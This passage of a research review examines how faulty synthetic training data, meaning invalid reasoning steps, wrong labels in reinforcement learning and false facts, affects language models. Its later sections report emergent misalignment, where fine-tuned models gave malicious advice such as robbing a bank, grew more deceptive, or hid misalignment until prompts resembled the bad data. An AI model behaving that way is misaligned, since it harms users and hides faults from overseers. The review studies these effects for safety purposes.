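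Unlike this artificial noise, a language model's errors follow patterns. If most attempts at problems like the tank problem drop the minus sign, the student trains on the same wrong step repeatedly, and that becomes the step it is most likely to imitate. More data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

### Invalid steps behind correct answers

Checking final answers catches many errors that spread to later steps but few isolated ones. Setlur and colleagues found that training on the wrong steps it misses can hurt a model. When they trained on more and more of the student's own solutions with correct final answers, keeping the number of problems fixed, accuracy stopped improving and eventually declined on GSM8K.

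Their explanation is that when a valid step follows an irrelevant or false one, fine-tuning raises the probability of the valid step given everything before it. The student may therefore come to treat the false step as a reason for the valid one. On a new problem, it writes the false step and does not recover.

To test this, the researchers chose steps after which the student would usually reach a wrong answer and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. The model trained on these solutions did worse than the one that had written them, and it often produced more such steps.

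The same wrong attempts can help if training marks them as wrong. Setlur and colleagues found the step in each failed attempt after which success became unlikely, then trained the model to prefer a correct solution over the attempt up to that step. This worked as well as having eight times as many synthetic problems. Training the model to prefer whole correct solutions over whole wrong ones did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, because it also penalised the good steps in the wrong solutions.

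Accuracy on final answers, the measure used in most of the experiments above, can hide damage to a model's reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) examined a student model before and after it learned from another model's medical reasoning. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps the audit could not settle. This result does not show that the student copied the errors from its training data.

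*Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) traced a fault in the student model to its training data. The teacher model was given the correct diagnosis before writing its reasoning traces, and sometimes called it the "ground truth" in them. The student copied the phrase on new cases, where it hadn't been given the diagnosis. Filtering out these traces reduced the phrase to 3 of 2,000 cases and significantly raised accuracy.

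### How far the findings conflict

The studies seem to disagree partly because they compare different things.

| Study | Teacher and student | Errors in the data | Compared with | Equal size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, MATH | Gemma 27B; 1.5B to 9B | All answers wrong | Human and correct generated solutions | Roughly |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B; mostly 1.7B to 8B | All answers wrong | Correct generated solutions | Roughly |
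| Guha and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1; 7B | Whatever the teacher got wrong | Filtered solutions | Yes, for the random half |
| Toshniwal and colleagues | Llama 405B; 8B | 10% to 80% wrong or mismatched | Original data | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet; 7B to 8B | Rejected pairs, many with sound arithmetic | Accepted pairs only | No |
| Setlur and colleagues | The student itself; 7B | Bad steps, all answers correct | The model before this training | Same problems |
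| Havrilla and Iyer | A program; 0.4B | Random errors at set rates | Error-free calculations | Yes |

Most of the reassuring results come from students that had already seen a lot of mathematics and competent teachers whose wrong solutions contained many valid steps. In those conditions, a wrong final answer is a poor guide to how useful a solution is. Pythia-410m had to learn its procedures from the training examples, and the students on Countdown could hardly do the task beforehand, so these models depended more on the data being right.

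The share of wrong answers therefore predicts the damage poorly. The sugar solution, which goes wrong at the end, counts the same as the lemonade solution, which is nonsense throughout. The bad steps that Setlur and colleagues inserted don't count at all, because those solutions all had correct answers. Counting invalid steps, and how often the same one recurs, would probably predict the damage better, but it is much harder to do.

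Larger students may tolerate more errors, as Havrilla and Iyer expected, but there is little direct evidence. In *Shape of Thought*, the advantage of training on correct rather than wrong answers was 4 points on MATH for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 2 points for the 9-billion-parameter one. On a test of 500 problems, a drop that small could easily be due to chance. The *Post-Reasoning* experiment with a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model doesn't test this, because it varied who wrote the explanations, not whether they were correct.

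## What wrong labels do in reinforcement learning

A student that imitates a solution with a wrong answer can still learn from its valid steps. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the student gets only a label, and a wrong label rewards a wrong answer. Some experiments with wrong labels have produced large gains, even though wrong labels would be expected to do more harm here than wrong solutions do in imitation.

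### How one wrong label changes the rewards

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares a student's attempts at the same problem. From the reward *r*ᵢ of each attempt *i*, which is 1 or 0, GRPO calculates the attempt's advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the stronger the effect.

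Suppose a student makes eight attempts at the tank problem, in which water drains out faster than it flows in. Three attempts correctly conclude that the tank never fills, two answer 66.7 minutes, and three make other mistakes. If the label is 66.7 minutes, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. With the right label, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484.

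| Attempts | Advantage with the right label | Advantage with the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Three that say "never" | +1.29 | −0.58 |
| Two that say 66.7 minutes | −0.77 | +1.73 |
| Three with other mistakes | −0.77 | −0.58 |

The wrong label penalizes the right answer as much as an arbitrary mistake. It also gives each attempt that matches it a stronger push than a correct attempt would have received under the right label, because fewer attempts match the wrong label and GRPO gives rarer successes more weight. The eight advantages add up to zero, so steps that all the attempts share get almost no net push. Training acts mainly on the steps where the attempts differ, such as the one that drops the minus sign.

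If no attempt matches the label, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The student then learns nothing from the problem.

### Large gains from wrong labels

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on labels meant to be wrong. They labelled the training problems by majority vote over the model's own answers and kept only the problems where the vote disagreed with the reference answer. They also tried other rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and the table shows how much each reward added.

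| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct label | 29.1 |
| Matching the majority vote, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| Matching a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Chance (half of all attempts) | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning brought out abilities the model already had from pretraining. Before this training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code. The model could not run the code, but answers with code were right more often than answers without it. Training with the faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any reinforcement learning.

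Code can't be the whole explanation, because wrong labels produced the same gain on MATH-500 even when the researchers rewarded only attempts without code. They suggest two other reasons for the gain. Many wrong labels were close to the right answer, so the attempts that matched them may have been mostly sound. Also, to match any label, the student has to finish its work and state an answer clearly.

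The gain from random rewards is stranger, because random rewards give every kind of attempt an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a lower limit of 0.72 and an upper limit of 1.08. Since a probability can't exceed 1, clipping can restrict random pushes downward but not upward. The upward pushes therefore have a larger effect on average, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

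Other researchers dispute what these gains mean. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains should be measured from the score a model can reach with a good prompt. The Python prompt supports their objection, since it alone added 15 points. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to test problems that the model had already seen in pretraining. Its main evidence, as reported in Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each. Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training activates memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the clipping explanation because the effect of clipping is too small.

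Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's pretraining, are another reason for caution. Correct labels had a clear advantage there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points. In the revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvement in ability.

### Rechecking the wrong labels

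*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found that eight of the supposedly wrong labels in a random sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the reference gave only one. In other cases, the answer matcher failed to recognise an equivalent form.

To keep only labels that were certainly wrong, Zhu and Kang asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem. They removed a label if a program or a GPT-5 judge found that it matched one of these answers. This excluded 16.4% of the items and left 12,769. Some of the excluded labels may still have been wrong, because GPT-5 Pro can make mistakes.

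They then trained the same model on the cleaned set. It scored lower than when trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. Training on the wrong labels worked no better than rewarding format alone, and on some tests the model scored up to 5.6 points lower.

The gap between correct and wrong labels on MATH-500 was 5 points in the earlier experiment and roughly twice that after the recheck. The two studies disagree more sharply about the format reward, which Shao and colleagues had found much less effective than wrong labels. The correct labels hidden in their data may partly explain this, but the training also differed. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the model trained on wrong labels peaked at about step 200 and then got worse, while the model trained on correct labels kept improving until about step 600. Shao and colleagues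 reported scores after 300 steps. Steps in the two studies may not be equivalent, but an experiment that stops early can miss much of the harm from wrong labels.

Zhu and Kang also varied the share of wrong labels. With 10% wrong, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with correct labels, and the gap grew steadily to 9.8 points with 100% wrong. The 1.5-point gap could be due to chance, but the steady decline is less likely to be, and they found no level of error that was clearly harmless. The models trained on wrong labels also wrote solutions that were 5% to 24% shorter.

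Wrong labels did more damage when a model had several attempts at each problem, as measured by pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. The model trained on wrong labels beat the untrained one only for *k* = 1. With more attempts, it fell up to 6.1 points behind, which suggests that it could no longer solve some problems the untrained model occasionally solved. Training on correct labels raised pass@*k* for every *k* tested.

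Random labels did the most harm. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. Unlike a random reward, a random label consistently favors one particular answer. Zhu and Kang made 16 attempts per problem, and if only one matches the label, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. A few such chance matches could push the model strongly towards guessing, although Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

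### Rewards for the model's own habits

The wrong labels in the main experiment were answers the model tended to give. During training, its average reward was about two and a half times as high with these labels as with correct ones, and the entropy of its next-token predictions was 9% lower on average. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which the model is quickly rewarded for a familiar mistake, becomes more confident in it and tries fewer alternatives.

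Part of the difference in reward follows from how Shao and colleagues built the dataset, because a wrong answer that won a majority vote is easy for the model to repeat. But pipelines that label synthetic problems by majority vote select their wrong labels in the same way, so a student that trains on its own votes would also earn these rewards from the start. (The effect can build up when a model keeps voting on its own labels over many rounds.)

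### Why random errors do less harm

Some experiments with faulty rewards have found little damage because their errors were random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short Python tasks and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. Reversing 20% of groups left the final score within 1 point of error-free training, and reversing 30% lowered it by about 2 points. At 40%, the score fell substantially. The evaluation had only 90 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in score at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

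A simple formula shows how these errors differ from wrong labels. Let *a* be the share of wrong attempts that earn a reward and *b* the share of right attempts that don't. The average reward for a right attempt then exceeds that for a wrong one by:

*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues theorize that random errors slow learning when *J* is positive and reverse it when *J* is negative. A verifier that reverses 20% of its verdicts has a *J* of 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the student still learns in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time the student returned to a problem, so a right answer marked wrong on one visit could be rewarded on the next.

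A wrong label never changes, so it rejects every right attempt. This means *b* is 1 and *J* is −*a*, which cannot be positive. In the tank example, two of the five wrong attempts match the label, so *J* is −0.4. If half the labels in a dataset were wrong in this way and the other half were right, the average *J* would be 0.3. Although that average is positive, training would always push the wrong way on the problems with wrong labels.

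This helps explain why corrective algorithms failed in Zhu and Kang's tests. With half the labels wrong, they tried five variants of GRPO that change how training scales advantages, clips updates or selects groups of attempts. None improved on ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct labels. One variant, PGFC, adjusts training for a known error rate, and Zhu and Kang gave it the true rate. But PGFC, like the related method *Noise-corrected GRPO*, assumes that errors occur at random, and an overall error rate doesn't show which labels are wrong.

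### Labels the student can and cannot reach

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide wrong labels into two types. Active labels are wrong answers that the student sometimes produces, so training can reinforce them. Inactive labels are wrong answers that it never produces, so every attempt earns 0 and the problem is merely wasted.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems. They used text that the model was unlikely to write as inactive labels, and wrong answers from its current attempts as active ones. They also tested Online Label Refinement (OLR), a method for repairing labels during training. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests, on which the model scored 24.8% before this training.

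| Share of labels wrong | Inactive | Inactive, with OLR | Active | Active, with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

Without OLR, active and inactive wrong labels had similar effects on mathematics when 30% to 70% of the labels were wrong. At 90%, active labels left the model worse than before training, while with inactive labels it still gained over 11 points from only 80 correctly labelled problems. Active labels also did more damage outside mathematics. With half the labels wrong, average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge was 49.1% with active labels and 57.2% with inactive ones.

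Yang and colleagues observed that early in training, the model's majority answers became more accurate even on mislabelled problems, apparently because skills it learned from correctly labelled problems carried over. OLR relies on this improvement, so for the first five passes through the data it only records the majority answer to each problem and its share of the attempts. After that, it replaces a problem's label with the current majority answer if the majority's share has been rising fast enough and that answer has been the majority answer more often than any other so far. With half the labels wrong and active, over 90% of the majority answers that OLR selected were correct.

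Averaged over the five levels of error, OLR added 3.6 points on mathematics with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. These gains seem fragile, however. With half the labels active and wrong, accuracy was 35.5% without OLR. With OLR, it was 41.9% when the required rise was set at 0.05, but only 35.4% at 0.025 and 36.8% at 0.075. On the larger Qwen3-8B, OLR added only 0.3 points with inactive labels and 1.2 with active ones. The gains were about as small on a Llama model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

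The theory behind OLR also assumes that the student is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label. A wrong label chosen by majority vote among the student's own answers usually violates this assumption. In the tank example, where 35% of attempts are right and 45% answer 66.7 minutes, the most common answer is the wrong label, so OLR would have nothing better to replace it with. OLR suits datasets whose labels came from another source, such as careless annotators or a different model.

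### How far the results apply beyond Qwen models

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, but other models often react differently to the same rewards. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, wrong labels also helped general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed on 30%.

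In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested both families by replacing correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the kind of error that majority voting tends to produce. In most settings, results stayed close to those with correct labels when up to 30% of labels were wrong. Qwen models continued to improve on mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on less familiar problems about graphs, got worse when 50% or more were wrong. The researchers had kept only problems that the model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts. The model was therefore able to produce the right answer to every problem, which may have made the models look more robust than they would be on unfiltered data.

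Llama earned nearly the same reward during training on mathematics however many labels were wrong. It seems to have memorised answers instead of learning how to derive them, and its reasoning often failed to support even its correct answers. The model family itself is probably not the cause. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did not improve under reinforcement learning with 70% of the labels wrong, but it did after Rahman and colleagues gave it more pretraining on mathematics and then fine-tuned it on worked reasoning traces.

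Zhu and Kang's final test covers much larger models and several families. The models had to translate questions into database queries, and the wrong labels came from human annotators. The researchers took 600 examples from BIRD, a standard collection, and found and corrected mistakes in 372 of them (62%). They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, including DeepSeek, Llama and GPT-OSS models, on either the original or the corrected examples. Every model did worse with the original ones, by 5.7 to 12.1 points. PGFC did not reliably help here either. This is the best evidence that the harm from wrong labels extends beyond small Qwen models and beyond mathematics, though people's mistakes in database queries may follow different patterns from a generator's mistakes in synthetic pairs.

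## False facts, overconfidence and wider changes in conduct

Faulty synthetic pairs can affect how well a student model solves problems, and also the facts it states, how often it admits ignorance and how it behaves on subjects absent from the training data.

### An adviser that learned false facts

In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, Md Millat Hosen traces false statements by a student model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to its training data. The model learned to advise people who want to study abroad, and its training data came from 2,676 conversations that Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, wrote in 2024. A script filled question templates with random details, so some questions were about degrees that don't exist, such as a master's in data science at Harvard Medical School. Other scripts checked the conversations for format, length, duplicates, repetition and balance of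 topics, but no step compared the answers with an outside source.

A judging model audited 40 of the training answers and found clear factual errors in 11 and less certain errors, such as a wrong accreditation body, in another five.

Hosen also put 50 new questions to both the fine-tuned model and the original. In a blind comparison, a judging model rated the original's answer better on 23 questions and the fine-tuned model's better on 9, with 18 ties. Hosen then checked some of the disagreements against government and university sources. On four questions, the fine-tuned model's answer confidently stated something false and the original's did not. For example, the fine-tuned model wrote that international students in Australia could join Medicare, the public health scheme, after six months. They generally can't, and their visas require private cover.

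The training data contained a version of each of the four errors, though not always in the same words. One training answer made the Medicare claim but gave the period as 12 months instead of six. Another listed Brazil among the countries eligible for Commonwealth scholarships, although Brazil is not in the Commonwealth.

The study is small and relies on a single judging model for both the comparison and the 11 of 40. The four errors come from questions on which that model had already scored the original higher, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but the outside sources confirm that the statements were false. Hosen has not yet tested whether the fine-tuned model is also less reliable on topics where its training answers were correct. If it were, false facts in the data could not be the whole explanation.

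Similarity to the reference answers, a common measure, was misleading. It rose from 0.098 for the original model to 0.161 for the fine-tuned one, but Gemini had written the reference answers too, so a model could raise its score by copying Gemini's mistakes.

Even true facts can cause problems if they are new to the student. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* summarizes a result by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), who found that models learn unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones during fine-tuning. Intensive training on new facts could also make hallucinations more frequent, possibly because the model learns to state details that its earlier training gave it no basis for. If so, checking every fact in a synthetic dataset would not fully remove the risk of hallucination.

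A lower score on factual tests does not always mean that a student model has learned false facts. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on text that language models had written without a prompt. Text from a Llama model of similar size often lowered its scores on tests of general knowledge and common misconceptions, while the Qwen model's own text was the most useful. The researchers suspect a mismatch between the two models but did not measure it directly.

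### Habits from ambiguous questions and fixed formats

A synthetic question-answer pair can also teach a model a bad habit even when the answer is true. The developers of Alice AI, a model from the Russian company Yandex, added questions and answers from a search system to its pre-training data. One Russian question about crows could mean how many eggs they lay, how long they sit on them or when they breed. The stored answer was that a crow lays four to six eggs between late March and May, with no mention of the ambiguity.

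After this training, the team asked the model a similar question meant to be about how long incubation takes. The model replied that a crow lays four to six eggs. When the prompt included one unrelated question and answer as an example, the model gave the breeding season instead. With two examples, it gave the intended answer, 18 to 19 days.

The synthetic answers about people's ages also followed a fixed format, which always included dates that nobody had asked for. The trained model added dates too. For example, it answered that the poet Lermontov lived 26 years and added "1814–1841". If the prompt contained an example with Pushkin's year of birth, the model gave only birth years when asked the ages of other dead writers, but still gave ages for living ones.

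*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* also warns that the effects may go further than these observations, with a model treating a birth date as a required part of any answer about age, or giving a date in place of an age. The team saw dates replace ages only for dead people, and only when the prompt contained an example with dates. It reports a few such cases but no rates, so the results don't show how common the problem is. When the team reworded the training pairs in varied styles and contexts, the effects disappeared on the examples it tested.

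The team had trained the model on synthetic questions about long documents that always contained the answer, and the model came to rely too heavily on supplied documents. Adding irrelevant documents to factual questions lowered its score by 30% to 40% relative to its score without them. Training on examples with irrelevant documents reduced the drop to 10%.

### Less willingness to say "I don't know"

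The reward in reinforcement learning can discourage a model from admitting ignorance even if every label is correct. Song and colleagues trained four models on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. After training, the models declined to answer at most 16% of the questions in any of three unanswerable sets, and usually 2% or less.

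The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares the two kinds of training. The first two pairs of columns show how often each model declined unanswerable questions, and the last pair shows its accuracy on AMC competition problems.

| Model | Word problems, ordinary | Word problems, with 10% | Factual questions, ordinary | Factual questions, with 10% | AMC accuracy, ordinary | AMC accuracy, with 10% |
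|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% | 55% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% | 57% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% | 15% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% | 57% | 47% |

The change largely restored the three larger models' ability to decline. The effect carried over to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although the added training problems were purely mathematical. The models still solved most of the problems they had solved before, so they were not simply answering "I don't know" to everything, which would score 100% on the unanswerable sets. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on AMC and by at most 5 on the other four tests of solvable problems.

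The model o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems by removing or changing conditions, and the researchers judged about 87% of a sample of its rewrites to be correct. If the same rate held in training, a little over 1% of all training problems were faulty rewrites. Some of these may have rewarded the model being trained for declining a problem that it could have solved.

Training on an ill-posed problem with an invented label should reduce a model's willingness to decline more than training on a sound problem. On a sound problem, "I don't know" and a wrong guess both earn nothing. But if a dataset labels the tank problem with 66.7 minutes, training rewards the model for giving that answer when it should object to the problem. Song and colleagues did not test training on such labels, and nobody else seems to have tested it directly.

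The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is older and more mixed. *R-Tuning* (2023) tested three LLaMA-type models on questions with false premises, using prompts that allowed them to decline. After ordinary fine-tuning, the share of questions declined fell from 24% to 6% for the 13-billion-parameter model but rose from 9% to 18% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Training designed to teach the models to admit ignorance raised the rates to between 87% and 97%. In Hosen's test, the original model declined or hedged on two of the 50 questions and the fine-tuned model on one, a difference too small to show an effect.

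Newer methods also restore the ability to decline, but sometimes with side effects. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which studies fine-tuning data matched to what a model already knows, one variant declined unanswerable questions much more reliably than the others. It also declined ordinary factual questions most often, so part of the gain may come from a general tendency to decline. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training that raised Qwen3-4B's rate of correct refusals to at least 79% on two sets of unanswerable questions. Qwen3-4B's score on AIME fell notably, while MiMo-7B's improved.

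### Bad conduct on unrelated subjects

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on one narrow kind of bad output can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that incorrect answers can have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance, science and mathematics, along with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers at a time.

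The researchers tested the models with 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced a misaligned model, but training on correct answers did not. A model trained only on wrong car maintenance advice was asked for ways to make money quickly, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

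Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment on average than training on obvious ones, such as advice never to see a doctor. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which classed absurd answers as incoherent instead of misaligned, since training on obvious errors produced more absurd answers. Still, the result suggests that making a wrong answer more believable does not make it safer to train on.

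Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when a grader consistently rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers. Training on accidentally wrong labels is different because each wrong label rewards one particular answer, which the student may have reached in an honest attempt to solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the many kinds of character that a model learns to imitate during pre-training. Training on wrong answers strengthens the characters who would give such answers, along with their other behavior. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into individual features. One feature responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

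In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with downloadable weights. They searched a million web documents for text that activated the features and found many stories about villains and domination.

### Later replications

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in many models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 18% to 39% of the time after training on harmful text. A similar model trained on insecure code did so 6% of the time. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests that the misbehavior spreads because, although models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, learning to misbehave in general is more stable and efficient.

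The broadest comparison comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that earlier work had linked to the effect and measured eight kinds of bad behavior separately. If *r* is the rate of a behavior before training and *r*′ the rate afterwards, their measure is:

shift = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

After training on wrong mathematics, the models gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but deception had an average shift of 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the behavior now occurs in every answer. A shift of that size would take a model from deceptive in 60% of its answers to deceptive in about 72%. A short test for broad malice can therefore miss a change in honesty. Loss of knowledge could account for some of the shift, because the researchers scored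 deception against reference answers, but most of the models lost little or no general ability.

The result for mathematics is milder than that of Wang and colleagues, who found broad misalignment after training GPT-4o on wrong mathematical answers. The models and datasets differ, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) suggests that format matters. Examples written as advice caused significantly more misalignment than examples with the same meaning written as code to complete, probably because the test questions also ask for advice. Worked mathematical solutions also look less like those questions than advice does.

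Susceptibility also varied widely between models. The average shift over all behaviors and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. This difference does not yet show that newer models are safer. The fine-tuning method changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of Qwen3.8's 64 layers, which may explain why it had so little effect, and Gemma-4-31B still had a shift of 0.425 in deception.

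### How much bad data it takes, and how to reverse the effect

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 to find out how much bad data causes misalignment. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only at 75% for insecure code. The feature linked to bad characters became more active at 5% bad data, a level at which no misaligned answers appeared.

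The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least on the standard questions. The researchers took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code for 35 steps, using fewer than 200 examples. Only 0.1% of its answers were then misaligned. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the insecure code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned.

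However, good data may partly hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembles the insecure code, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned. That rate is low, but the model gave none before it was trained on insecure code.

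Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more misalignment. With the Python prompt, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned when 20% of the training examples were insecure code. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. The 75% threshold for code therefore applies only to prompts that don't resemble the bad data.

In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Accidental errors can also cluster in one kind of problem, so a test on other kinds could miss their effects.

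### Errors that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers deliberately used bad answers, usually at high rates. Ordinary synthetic data can contain a similar share of faulty answers, but the faults tend to be milder. In the audits of the Nemotron mathematics set, for example, the judges considered most of the faulty solutions partly correct.

The apparent purpose of a bad answer also affects whether training on it changes a model's wider conduct. Betley and colleagues trained models on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for legitimate purposes, such as teaching. These models behaved normally on ordinary questions. However, Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt resembled those requests. A failed attempt at a mathematics problem also suggests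 no bad intent, so training on it may be less likely to cause misalignment, though these experiments did not test that.

Wang and colleagues came closest to testing accidental errors. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that people had written, including 5,039 poor answers to mathematics questions and 6,000 pieces of code with security flaws. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent. After they excluded models that were too incoherent, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset.

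Other evidence suggests that this was a different effect. Bad human answers caused only slightly more misalignment than good ones, and not consistently. They barely activated the feature linked to bad characters. When GPT-4o lightly reworded some of the human answers, the models trained on them became more coherent and less misaligned, so unfamiliar writing may have caused part of the trouble. Wang and colleagues do not rule out that human errors could cause emergent misalignment, especially in data that is more clearly malicious.

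Their test also leaves out the errors that language models make by accident, which are the ones in most synthetic pairs. None of the studies described above tested whether training on such errors causes emergent misalignment. *We Need a Better Way to Evaluate Emergent Misalignment* began as an attempt to find the effect in real, harmless fine-tuning data. After the first tests, its authors turned to the evaluation itself, because they doubted whether many of the answers classed as misaligned really were.

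## How errors grow when a model trains on its own problems

Most of the student models described so far trained once, on data from another source. A model that writes its own problems and labels can train on its mistakes again in every round, because what it learns in one round affects the data it produces for the next.

### Rewards for a split vote

R-Zero, the system by Huang and colleagues, is such a loop. It starts from two copies of one base model, with no outside problems or answers. One copy, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and the other, the Solver, answers them. Each round has three stages:

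1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The Challenger trains for five steps on a reward that is highest when the Solver's answers split evenly.
2. The Challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the label. A question stays in the training set if 3 to 7 of the ten answers match its label.
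3. The Solver trains for 15 steps on these questions and earns a reward for each answer that matches the label.

If *p̂* is the share of answers that match the most frequent one, the Challenger's reward is:

*r* = 1 − 2 × |*p̂* − ½|

The reward is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.4 when eight agree and 0 when all ten do. A separate penalty lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

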